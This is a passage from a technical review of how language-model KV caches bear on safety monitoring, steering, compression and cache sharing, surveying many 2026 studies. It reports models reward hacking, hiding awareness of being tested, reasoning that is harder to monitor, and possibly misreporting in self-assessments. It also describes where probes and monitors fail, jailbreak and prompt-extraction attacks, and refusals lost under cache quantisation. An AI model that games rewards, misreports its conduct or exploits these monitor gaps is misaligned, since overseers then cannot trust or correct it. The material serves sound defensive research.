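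The server has every entry's position, so a monitor can undo the rotation before scoring the key. It could also use only the dimension pairs that turn slowly. In Qwen3-8B, the slowest pair turns by only about 2 degrees over 32,768 tokens, but using a few such pairs discards most of the key. Qwen3 also normalises each head's key before rotating it, so the score is not strictly linear in the residual vector even after the rotation is undone. The extra work may be worthwhile, since researchers have found a harm-related direction in key space.

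### Information missing from the transcript

Kontonis and colleagues measured how much a cache retains about text that the model can no longer read. They put a random five-digit code in one of the reasoning blocks that a MEMENTO model summarises and then deletes. They then trained a small neural network to predict each digit from the keys and values of a nearby summary. Random guessing would get each digit right 10% of the time.

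| Summary that the probe reads | Could the model read the block when writing it? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one before the block | No, the block did not exist yet | About 10% | About 10% |
| The block's own summary | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| The next summary | No, the block was gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The text of the summaries was unrelated to the code. The last row shows that one summary's entries passed some of the information on to the next, and the first row rules out a flaw in the set-up that would let any summary reveal the code. These figures are for single digits, though. If the errors were independent, the probe on Qwen3-8B would recover the whole code about 12% of the time from the block's own summary and 0.14% of the time from the next one.

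The signal that reached the next summary was almost entirely in the upper layers. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on the fourth layer got 10.8% of these digits right, and one on the last layer got 26.5%. A monitor that read only the lower layers would miss the signal. In a four-layer toy model, the signal faded with distance but persisted for up to seven steps along the chain of summaries. It did not grow as training improved the model's accuracy, so Kontonis and colleagues attribute it to the architecture rather than to anything the model learned.

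An operator can close part of this gap by logging the deleted reasoning, which was ordinary text when the model wrote it. Logging does not help with influences that never appeared as text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) creates such an influence by adding a steering vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while the model builds the cache for a user's message and a reply whose wording is already fixed. The experiment then removes the vector, asks the model whether anyone injected a concept, and measures the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The paper finds that models can detect such injections. Since the wording is fixed and the steering has stopped, the evidence must come from the cache.

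A monitor may also detect this kind of influence from the model's activations after the model has read the cache, without reading the cache directly. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) tests attack images that can affect a later turn only through retained cache entries. A linear probe on the residual stream at that turn detected the influence with an AUC of 0.91 over 788 conversations. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95 at every distance from 2,800 tokens up, and the probe was always tested on images left out of its training. But there were only 20 images, and the probe's input is a difference between residual vectors, so a live monitor would need a suitable vector to compare with.

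Transcripts would be even less complete if models exchanged caches. Methods such as Cache-to-Cache and KVComm let one language model pass cached vectors to another instead of writing it a message. A token from Qwen3's vocabulary of about 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while its cache entry in Qwen3-8B takes up about 1.2 million bits. The entry surely carries far less usable information than that, but it can hold a great deal that the token does not convey. This difference can matter. With the borrowed cache in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new model sometimes gave a different answer to the same question about the same text. A monitor would have to read the vectors as they pass between the models, or read the receiving model's residual stream afterwards.

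### Signals of hallucinations and jailbreaks

Probing for a planted code is a laboratory exercise, and a working detector requires more than a measurable signal. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It projects the image tokens' cached keys onto their main direction of variation and measures how strongly the result correlates with the tokens' order in the sequence. On the MME benchmark, the correlation was 1.62 times as high for hallucinated answers as for faithful ones. This ratio compares group averages and doesn't measure how many hallucinations a threshold would catch or how many faithful answers it would flag.

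*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts produce strong and consistent signals in the hidden states of several model families. These signals are enough to detect the prompts and often to disrupt the attack. A probe on cached values might work as well, but only if multiplication by W_v preserves the relevant directions.

### Letting the model assess its own conversation

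In the most developed monitor that uses the cache, the model reads the cache through its own attention. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes this system, which Anthropic runs in production. After each of Claude's replies, the system appends a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude's answer states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The conversation is already in the cache, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

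On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with that classifier, not detection of confirmed misuse. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

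A 1% false-positive rate still produces many false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would yield 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of flags would be correct. This makes the priority score important.

Self-assessment also needs far more memory traffic than a probe. If Qwen3-8B wrote a 50-token assessment of a 32,768-token conversation, it would read the 4.5 GiB cache about 50 times, whereas a probe on one layer's values would read 64 MiB once. But the assessment gives the operator an explanation and a type of harm instead of only a score. The server can delete the assessment's cache entries afterwards without affecting those of the conversation.

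The method has an obvious weakness, because the same cache shapes both the reply and the assessment. A jailbreak that changes the reply may change the assessment too, and a misbehaving model may generate a false report of what it did. Anthropic uses the method as one layer among several.

A hybrid approach is to ask the model a question but read the answer from its activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual baseline as logistic regression on one layer's activations. In their "prompted probing", the model is first given a prompt about the monitoring task, and then the probe is applied. When the conversation is already in the cache, the added prompt takes little extra compute, and the model does not have to write anything.

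### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tests probes on the hidden states of six open models acting as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The standard evaluation compares the moment after an agent has read an injection with other moments from the same attacked runs. These moments also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read.

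Those differences alone were nearly enough for classification. A classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any access to the model, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes.

Kale and Vishwanath then built matched controls for each attack, all at the same moment of the same task. A "clean twin" has no injection. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. A harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something ordinary, such as bring a laptop to a workshop. They also trained new probes with twins and look-alikes among the negative examples. At the default threshold, the median share of cases flagged was:

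| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text, without the formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probes also used a different classifier, but that explains little of the drop in false alarms. When trained on the standard data, that classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. Adding clean examples from the same moments as the attacks helped much more than adding the same number from other moments.

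False alarms cost money because each one triggers a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and that each check takes one second. For a million outputs, the standard probe would lead to 88 hours of checking at the default threshold, and the new probe would lead to 21 hours.

The benefit is smaller with a strict threshold. When the threshold flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the new probes caught 95% of the attacks that fooled the agent in familiar applications, compared with 79% for the standard probes. Most of that gain came from the classifier, which reached 91% on the standard data. In new applications, with the threshold set on each application's own traffic, the standard probes caught 87% and the new probes caught 74%.

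A simple word-frequency classifier trained on the matched data distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe of the model's internal states did. But the classifier's threshold from the training applications did not transfer to new ones, where it caught 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe.

Cache probes need the same controls, since a value probe is a restricted form of residual probe. A probe on keys may learn the position shortcut even more easily, because the rotation encodes position directly in the vector. Undoing the rotation removes only this direct signal, since the model can also infer its place in the conversation from the text. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who optimise their text to evade the probe.

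### Activation monitors in production

Companies already run activation monitors, typically as the cheap first stage of a cascade that sends suspicious cases to a larger model. Kale and Vishwanath cite deployments in which such a cascade cut costs by more than a factor of ten, and note that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The layers above them are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

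*AI Safety at the Frontier, Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares two probe designs that differ in what they read. Anthropic's probes read every layer and classify the user's message together with the reply, to detect misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and only the input, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing jailbreaks still got past every method DeepMind tested more than 1% of the time. Neither system addresses misbehaviour by the model itself, or the possibility that reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probe.

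*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies probes to misbehaviour of this kind. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by cheating, for example by copying a known solution from memory. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Its researchers derived a direction from simple synthetic code examples by subtracting average activations, and found that the direction also responds to ordinary text about cheating and gaming a metric. Their probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning missed.

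In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly.

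*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. One copy of the model turns a residual vector into a description, another turns the description back into a vector, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Running a language model for every vector takes much more compute than running a probe, so the method suits selected tokens better than a whole conversation. The tool would need new training to read a cache, because one layer's key and value do not determine the residual vector they came from.

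## What compression does to safety, steering and monitoring

Most of the edits and monitors described so far assume that the cache holds one exact entry for every token. To save memory, servers often compress the cache, and each type of compression breaks this assumption in its own way:

| Compression | What happens to a token's entry | An edit aimed at that token | A monitor reading that token |
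|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | The server deletes it | Disappears with the entry | Finds nothing, or reads another token in its slot |
| Quantisation | It stays in place with rounded numbers | May vanish if it is smaller than the rounding step | Gets a noisy input |
| Merging | The server folds it into another token's entry | Also changes what other tokens contribute | Reads a mixture |
| Chunked compression | The model writes one entry for several tokens | Has no separate entry to change | Reads a summary that depends on where the chunk begins |

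*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out that eviction is irreversible. Some systems instead keep the whole cache and let each query read only part of it. This reduces memory traffic but not memory use, and it leaves every entry available to a monitor. Some eviction methods choose which tokens to keep separately for each attention head, so one head can keep a token that another discards. A monitor that undoes the rotation of keys needs a record of each remaining token's original position.

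Quantisation stores each number in 8, 4 or 2 bits instead of 16. It causes larger errors in keys than in values, because a few of a key's dimensions have very large ranges. Suppose one dimension has a range of 30 and another has a range of 2. Four bits divide a shared scale into 15 steps of 2, so the smaller dimension keeps at most two distinct levels. If that dimension had its own scale, its steps would be 0.13.

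### Evicting the middle token

In the three-token example from the first section, the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the values were 1, 0 and −1, and the output was 0.575. Evicting the middle token gives:

| Token | exp(score) | New weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.389 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.119 | −1 | −0.119 |
| Sum | 8.389 | 1 | | 0.762 |

The middle token had added nothing to the output, but its removal raises the output by 0.187 because its attention passes to the other two. For any evicted token j, the change is:

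```
o_new − o = aⱼ (o − vⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)
```

Eviction also changes how much edits to the remaining tokens affect the output. Raising the first value by 1 raises the output by 0.665 before eviction and by 0.881 after, so a steering strength tuned on a full cache may be too high for a compressed one.

Once the token is evicted, the server can't calculate how much the output changed. If the evicted value had been 10 instead of 0, the full cache would have given 3.02, but the compressed one would still give 0.762. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that when a deterministic method ignores values in choosing what to evict, nothing left in the cache can reliably reveal the error.

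Their alternative keeps each less important token with a known probability π and adds log(1/π) to its attention score. A token kept with probability 0.25 therefore counts four times, standing in for similar tokens that the server deleted. They estimate the error from the spread among the kept tokens. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the resulting bound covered the true error in about 97% of 12,096 cases.

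In thirty-turn conversations with 10% of the cache, a system that used this estimate to decide when to go back to the earlier conversation answered 97% of recall questions correctly, compared with 9% for ordinary eviction. Much of that gain must come from going back, since random eviction alone also failed badly when it happened before the question arrived. On long-document tests, the model's confidence in its answer predicted errors better than the estimate did, but the estimate was better at identifying which errors eviction had caused.

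### Some instructions disappear first

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested eviction on prompts that contain several instructions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and the 541 prompts of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The five methods they compared favour different parts of a prompt:

| Method | Tokens it keeps | Instructions it tends to favour |
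|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few and the most recent | Later ones |
| SnapKV | Those that the last few prompt tokens attend to most | Later ones |
| H2O | Those that later tokens attend to most on average | Later ones |
| TOVA | Those that the last token attends to most | The confidentiality rule described below, in either order |
| K-Norm | Those with the shortest keys | Earlier ones, slightly |

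Accuracy fell at different rates for different kinds of instruction. Under light compression with StreamingLLM, Llama almost always followed instructions about which language to use, but it soon stopped following them as compression increased. Some instructions are harder to preserve, but this only partly explains the difference, because the ranking of instruction types changed at lighter compression in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one.

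The case study uses a system prompt with two parts, a defence against disclosing the model's instructions and a directive on how to do its task. Chen, Geh and colleagues compressed only the system prompt, then either gave the model a normal request or asked it to repeat all previous instructions. They measured leakage by how much of the directive's text appeared in the reply.

When the defence came first, the models kept following the directive under heavy compression but began to reveal it. Leakage rose with compression, then fell because the models had lost the text they would have leaked, so low leakage at extreme compression does not show that the defence works. When the directive came first, the models stopped following it much sooner as compression increased.

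Uneven eviction explains much of this. Suppose the defence has 100 tokens, the directive after it has 300, and the server keeps 200. StreamingLLM keeps only the first few tokens and the end of the directive, so it loses nearly all of the defence. Any traces of the defence in the directive's entries were evidently not enough to keep the defence working. Evicting evenly is not enough, though. K-Norm removes similar shares of both parts and still performs badly, because it keeps the wrong tokens within each.

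Chen, Geh and colleagues propose two changes that leave the total amount of compression the same. A whitelist protects chosen tokens, in this case the words "do not disclose" and the refusal the model should give. Fair eviction keeps the same fraction of each part, which in the example means 50 tokens of the defence and 150 of the directive. The score below is the average of the gain in directive accuracy and the drop in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with 40% to 70% of entries evicted:

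| Method | Whitelist, Llama | Whitelist, Qwen | Fair eviction, Llama | Fair eviction, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Every average is positive, but five of the 20 are smaller than their reported spread. When the average also includes lighter compression, starting at 10%, fair eviction makes K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen. Both changes require the operator to mark where each instruction begins and ends. This is easy for a fixed system prompt, the only case tested, but harder for text that arrives during a conversation.

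### Refusals after rounding and merging

Quantisation deletes no instructions, but it can still stop a model from refusing. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, counted how many of a model's refusals turned into compliance when they quantised its cache. They then applied a repair chosen for each model:

| Model | Bits | Refusals lost | Repair | Refusals lost after repair |
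|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | Keep the first two layers at 16 bits | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Separate scale for every 64 dimensions | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | Separate scale for every 64 dimensions | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Separate scale for every 64 dimensions | 2.7% |

Mistral is the most worrying case because its perplexity rose by only 3%, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the problem. Qwen's perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, which any check would catch. But Qwen also lost 30.3% of its refusals on a vLLM server with one standard 8-bit format, and 7.1% with a more precise one. Quantising only the keys reproduced at least 76% of the damage in eight of nine models, as the problem of uneven ranges would suggest.

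Merging and eviction can affect attacks in opposite directions. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 harmful requests on older 7-billion-parameter models. An attack that puts examples of harmful compliance in the prompt never succeeded against LLaMA-2 with a full cache, but succeeded 34% of the time with a merging method called CaM. CaM also cut LLaMA-2's score on a document-question test from 20.2 to 0.9, so the damage extended well beyond safety.

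Eviction often made attacks less successful. An attack that appends an optimised string to a harmful request worked on LLaMA-2 54% of the time with a full cache and 16% of the time with SnapKV at its smallest cache size. Ma and colleagues argue that SnapKV deletes the harmful request because the string draws attention away from it. But the attack was optimised against the full cache, and an attacker who knew about the compression might do better.

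### A harm direction that guides eviction

*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) adds a safety signal to FastKV, an existing compressor that processes every token in the lower layers and then passes only the most important ones to the upper layers. FastKV made Llama-3.1-8B easier to jailbreak. When an attack model wrote the prompts, the average attack success rate over ten runs was 0.299 with a full cache and 0.632 with FastKV keeping 25% of tokens.

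They build the signal as follows:

1. They take 312 harmful requests and have another model turn each into a harmless one with similar wording. A request for a script that exploits vulnerabilities becomes a request for one that detects and patches them.
2. They run Llama on all the requests and average the keys at layer 15 over each request's tokens.
3. In each key-value head, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the harm direction.
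4. For a new prompt, they measure how far each token's key points along this direction and average over the heads. This is the token's harm score h.

A token with a high harm score becomes less likely to survive:

```
retention score = a − λ · ā · max(h − θ, 0)
```

Here a is FastKV's importance score for the token, ā is the average importance, λ is the penalty strength, and θ is a threshold of about −0.99, halfway between the scores of typical harmful and harmless prompts. A typical harmful prompt scores −0.66, so a token with that score loses 3.3 times the average importance when λ is 10. The first four tokens and the most important 30% are exempt from the penalty.

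| Setting | Jailbreak success | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | Not in this sweep | 49.23 |
| FastKV (λ = 0) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| λ = 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| λ = 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| λ = 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| λ = 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

The main results use FastKV as the baseline. Jailbreak success fell from 0.68 to 0.13, and the score on LongBench, a set of 16 long-document tasks, fell by 1.07 points. Compared with the full cache, the LongBench score fell by 2.66 points. The jailbreak figures come from one model and one random seed.

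The harm direction distinguished 104 new harmful requests from 104 harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.996, so keys at layer 15 contain information about whether a request is harmful, at least for requests of this kind. This does not show that the information is specific to keys, and earlier research found a refusal direction in the residual stream. It also does not show that the model uses the information to refuse. A more direct test would be to shift the keys along the harm direction, without evicting any, and see whether refusals change.

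The jailbreak results show only that the score helps choose which tokens to evict. The penalty removes the tokens that look most harmful, so the attack may fail because the model can no longer read the request. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation for SnapKV. Ni and Lao don't report a comparison with a random direction, which would show whether this particular direction matters.

They also count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* that this can mislead. When they evicted 70% of Qwen2.5-3B's cache, the refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% by keywords but stayed at about 99% by a trained classifier. A human judge agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 disputed cases. The model was still refusing, but without the standard phrases. Some of the replies counted as successful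 attacks in FastKV's 0.68 may therefore be refusals. It is unclear how many, because Chen, Zhou and colleagues did not test FastKV and found no such gap with SnapKV. On another set of harmful prompts, the classifier's refusal rate also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%, so eviction can reduce actual refusals too.

### Weak spots that repeat every few tokens

In some layers, DeepSeek-V4 caches one compressed entry for every four tokens. *Periodic Weak Spots* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that a token's place in this cycle, called its phase, affects how well the model can retrieve it.

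The main test gave the model about 16,000 key-value pairs (here, pairs of tokens in the text) in a 128K-token prompt and asked for the value paired with one key. Shifting the pairs by a few tokens, while keeping the pairings, the prompt length and the question's position the same, changed accuracy by up to 40.2 percentage points in the base versions of DeepSeek-V4. Post-training reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them. In a coding example, lengthening a decorative comment at the top of a file one character at a time made the model switch between a right and a wrong completion every two tokens.

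To test whether compression was the cause, Zhu and colleagues trained small models with and without it. The compressed models had accuracy gaps of up to 78 points, compared with at most 6.1 for models with full attention. The pattern followed the spacing between compressed entries, even when the chunks overlapped. Chunk boundaries that separate a key from its value don't fully explain the gaps. In a model with eight-token chunks, this separation happens at only one phase, but accuracy varied by more than 50 points among the other seven.

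To find the attention heads responsible, Zhu and colleagues then replaced one head's output at a time with its average over other prompts. With full attention, this hurt retrieval about equally at every position, but with compression, replacing some heads' outputs hurt it mainly at certain phases. In the eight-token model, these were the phases that the heads' learned compression weights favoured.

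These knockouts show that some heads matter more at some phases, but not why. Shifting the learned weights by one to three places largely shifted the accuracy pattern within a chunk, which is stronger evidence that the weights shape it. But the shift did not fix the phase where a boundary splits the pair, and models that average each chunk without learned weights also had weak phases. In DeepSeek-V4, the knockouts replaced the attention output of whole layers, so they reveal less about individual heads. Zhu and colleagues do not claim to have found a single cause for large models.

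In cache patching, two prompts whose lengths differ by one token may therefore have differently compressed entries for all the text that follows. A monitor could miss an instruction at one phase that it would catch at another. Nobody has tested this, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether shifting a harmful request by a few tokens affects whether a model refuses it.

### Which methods have been tested under compression

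The most direct evidence is about monitors that read only the output, and it comes from the comparison of keywords with a classifier. Xie and Alanwar's estimate works under eviction, but it detects lost information rather than harmful behaviour. The closest test of probes on the cache is the MEMENTO experiment, where probes read traces of deleted reasoning from the remaining entries, but those entries were not quantised and the model had been trained to work with the deletions. AnchorKV reads its harm direction before eviction, so its AUROC does not apply to probes that run after it. Self-assessment would miss an evicted passage because the model can no longer read it.

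There is less evidence on steering. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) tests activation steering on models with quantised weights, which is different from quantising the cache. The results described earlier for cache steering, CachePrune and KVEraser come from uncompressed caches.

The designs of these methods suggest where compression would cause problems. Belitsky and colleagues shift a single entry near the end of the prompt. A compressor that keeps only recent tokens would eventually delete that entry as the reply grew, ending the direct effect of the steering. V-Steer, from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, strengthens an instruction without raising the attention it receives in the same layer, so a compressor that ranks tokens by attention could delete the instruction about as readily as before. Liu and colleagues keep their added entries in a separate bank, so eviction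 from the conversation's cache would not remove them.

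## Sharing caches across requests, users and model versions

A server can also save work by using one cache for many requests. The requests may come from different users, and the model that reads the entries may not be the one that wrote them. Whether the reuse is exact depends on what has changed in between. Each layer computes a token's value from its residual vector h with a matrix W_v, and h reflects the text before the token and the weights of all lower layers. The same holds for keys. This gives three kinds of reuse:

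| What the requests share | What differs | Is reuse exact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prefix and the same model | Only the text that follows | Yes, apart from rounding | Neither h nor W_v changes |
| The same passage in a new context | The text before it | No | Above the first layer, h reflects the old context |
| The same text under another model version or adapter | The weights | No | h changes, and often W_v does too |

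Even in the first case, rounding can change what a model does. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran 80 multi-step agent tasks with prefix caching on and off, sending one request at a time with the same random seed. Turning the cache on changed the agent's course in 36.2% of the tasks with 16-bit weights and in 75.0% with 4-bit weights. With caching off, none of 800 repeated runs diverged. Caching changed the outcomes of individual tasks but not average accuracy. The result also depended on what earlier requests had left in the cache, so reproducing an agent's mistake may require the state of the cache as well as the text.

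### Passages that bring their old context along

An assistant that searches documents often places the same document after different system prompts, dates or other documents, so prefix caching cannot match it. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a production service where exact prefix caching could serve only 8% of requests.

*KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) extends vLLM to reuse a document's cached entries wherever the document appears. The server stores the keys before rotation and rotates them for each new position, but does not recompute what the entries contain. In a simulated workload where a few documents were very popular and 20% of requests shared a fixed prefix, 63.9% of tokens came from a 30 GB cache, compared with 3.3% for prefix caching at the same capacity.

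The entries can carry private information from their original context. Ikeda and colleagues wrote prompts that began with "My name is" and one of 100 common surnames, followed by a passage that ended with a request to recall the name. They kept only the passage's entries. A later prompt combined these entries with a question and asked for the name again. The model gave the right surname in at least one of three attempts for 35 of the 100 names. It never gave the surname when the original prompt contained no name.

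This is close to a worst case because the cached passage contained a request for the name, which made the name useful to carry forward. An ordinary document would probably retain less. But the digits that probes recovered from MEMENTO's summaries were unrelated to the summaries' text, so a passage can carry some private information without mentioning it. An attacker could also use the effect to contaminate a shared passage.

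Prefix caching prevents this kind of transfer, because a request can match a cache entry only if the request already contains all the text before that entry. To get similar protection, Ikeda and colleagues compute each document's cache in a separate request that contains nothing from any user. This takes an extra prefill the first time someone needs the document.

Even a clean cache lacks information from the new context. Suppose one document says that a prize went to the author of *Blue Harbour*, and another names that author. In a normal prefill, the second document's tokens can attend to the first, so their cache entries can record that the named author won the prize. If the server cached the documents separately, the model has to make that connection while processing the question's tokens.

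For gpt-oss-120b, answers about a single scientific paper scored 0.42 whether the cache was reused or recomputed. On three sets of questions that combine several documents, reuse lowered the scores from 0.71 to 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.50 and from 0.61 to 0.40. Removing the irrelevant documents narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when a model judges several candidate answers, interaction between the candidates is crucial for preserving the choices it would make after a normal prefill.

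### Repairing a reused passage

KVShareArena compares repairs on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. For each model and test, it measures how much of the documents' benefit a method preserves:

```
recovery = (F_method − F_none) / (F_full − F_none)
```

F is the word-overlap score of the answers. F_none is the score without the documents, and F_full is the score when the model recomputes the whole prompt. On questions about several Wikipedia articles, the documents are worth 0.338 to Qwen3-8B. Correcting only the positions recovers 3% of that, or about 0.01. These are averages over the five models:

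| Method | Scientific papers | One long document | Several articles | Time to first token saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the positions only | 63.0% | 55.0% | 20.9% | |
| LegoLink: also recompute two tokens per passage | 80.2% | 73.2% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| CacheBlend: recompute about 15% of tokens | 86.8% | 80.7% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| APE: adjust attention across passages | 60.5% | 70.2% | 49.6% | 89.6% |
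| KVPacket: add trained tokens around each passage | 78.8% | 73.7% | 51.8% | 89.6% |

None of these repairs recovers much more than half of the benefit when the answer depends on several articles. A method called KVCOMM recovers 99.9%, but it saves only 17.9% of the time to first token, because it recomputes the prompt whenever a question involves documents it has not processed before.

The right repair also depends on the model. On the questions about several articles, correcting positions alone recovers 41% of the benefit in Llama-3.1-8B, far more than in Qwen3-8B. CacheBlend raises Qwen's figure to 44% but does not help Llama.

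By the same measure, gpt-oss-120b recovered about 82% in the test by Ikeda and colleagues that uses the same type of question. This comparison is loose because the prompts and samples differ. The gap may exist because gpt-oss-120b reasons before it answers and can connect the documents while reasoning. Reasoning similarly helped Qwen3-8B recover from an edited fact.

### Reuse between versions of a model

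A coding agent and a testing agent may run different fine-tuned versions of one model on the same files. *DroidSpeak* (2024) was the first work on sharing a cache between such versions layer by layer. When one model used the other's entire cache, its answers became much worse, though still better than those of the model that had written the cache. When it reused only one layer of the cache at a time, just a few layers noticeably harmed its answers. DroidSpeak therefore recomputes a few layers and reuses the rest.

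Testing one layer at a time can miss errors that build up across many reused layers, as they did when Tao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash an older version's cache. Recomputing a layer requires the residual vectors that enter it, which in Qwen3-8B take twice as much memory as the layer's keys and values. These vectors also come from the other model unless the server reruns all the lower layers.

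The version of DroidSpeak that Liu, Huang and colleagues published at the networked systems conference NSDI in 2026 reports up to four times the throughput, and prefill about 3.1 times as fast, with negligible loss of quality. Models that share a cache must have the same architecture.

When the versions differ only by a LoRA adapter, the server can split each entry into two parts:

```
v = W_v x + B (A x)
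```

The first term uses the base model's weights, and the second is the adapter's contribution. With an adapter of rank 32, A x has 32 numbers, while a full value in Qwen3-8B has 1,024. *LRAgent* (2026) shares the base part among adapters and handles the low-rank part separately, which preserved accuracy better than earlier methods, including DroidSpeak. The split is approximate because, above the first layer, x depends on the adapter's effect in the layers below, so the base part differs slightly between adapters.

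The simplest approach is to reuse the base model's cache unchanged. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) tested this with two adapters for Qwen3-1.7B, one for questions about documents and one for arithmetic. With 8K tokens of context, the first token arrived about 16 times sooner, but the experiment did not establish that the answers were as good. Reuse also saved little memory, because the software copied the shared entries for each adapter.

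Exact sharing is possible if fine-tuning doesn't change the part of the model that writes the cache. *ICaRus* (Woo, Kil and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into a part that produces keys and values and a part that predicts tokens from them, and trains only the second. The resulting models write identical caches, so they can use each other's entries without repair.

KVShareArena also tests repair methods on passages that a different version of the model has cached separately. Most methods scored less than 0.02 lower in word overlap, on average, than with passages the model had cached itself. KVPacket did significantly worse in 12 of 18 tests, by up to 0.146, because its added tokens had been fitted to one model's caches. Refitting them removed the loss and took about 20 GPU-hours for each new model that produced caches. When the caches came from a model with a different pretraining run,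 methods lost up to 0.32, which is about as much as the documents add to the score in many of these tests.

### Safety behaviour that moves with the cache

Nearly all these experiments measure how well a model answers questions, summarises text or writes code. Such measures may miss an important risk, because in the swaps by Loos and Eberle, refusals, sycophancy and misalignment often moved with the cache, while abilities mostly stayed with the weights.

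Loos and Eberle cite more direct evidence from *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reused a base model's cache in its instruction-tuned version. Most of the instruction-tuned models became more harmful, and reusing values had a larger effect than reusing keys. In another study they cite, misaligned fine-tuned models regained their alignment when given the base model's cache for everything before the user's question. In both cases, the model reading the cache became more like the model that had written it. Sharing is therefore riskier when the model that wrote the cache is the less safe of the two, as a base model usually is.

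Stronger training made refusing less dependent on the model's own cache, as it did for answering in German. Loos and Eberle's Qwen2.5, fine-tuned at ten times the default learning rate, still refused in 100% of its answers when using the base model's cache. But it had learned to refuse harmless requests, and such a narrow habit may be easier to preserve than a judgement about harm. Lin and colleagues studied models that had gone through full instruction tuning, and most of those models still became more harmful.

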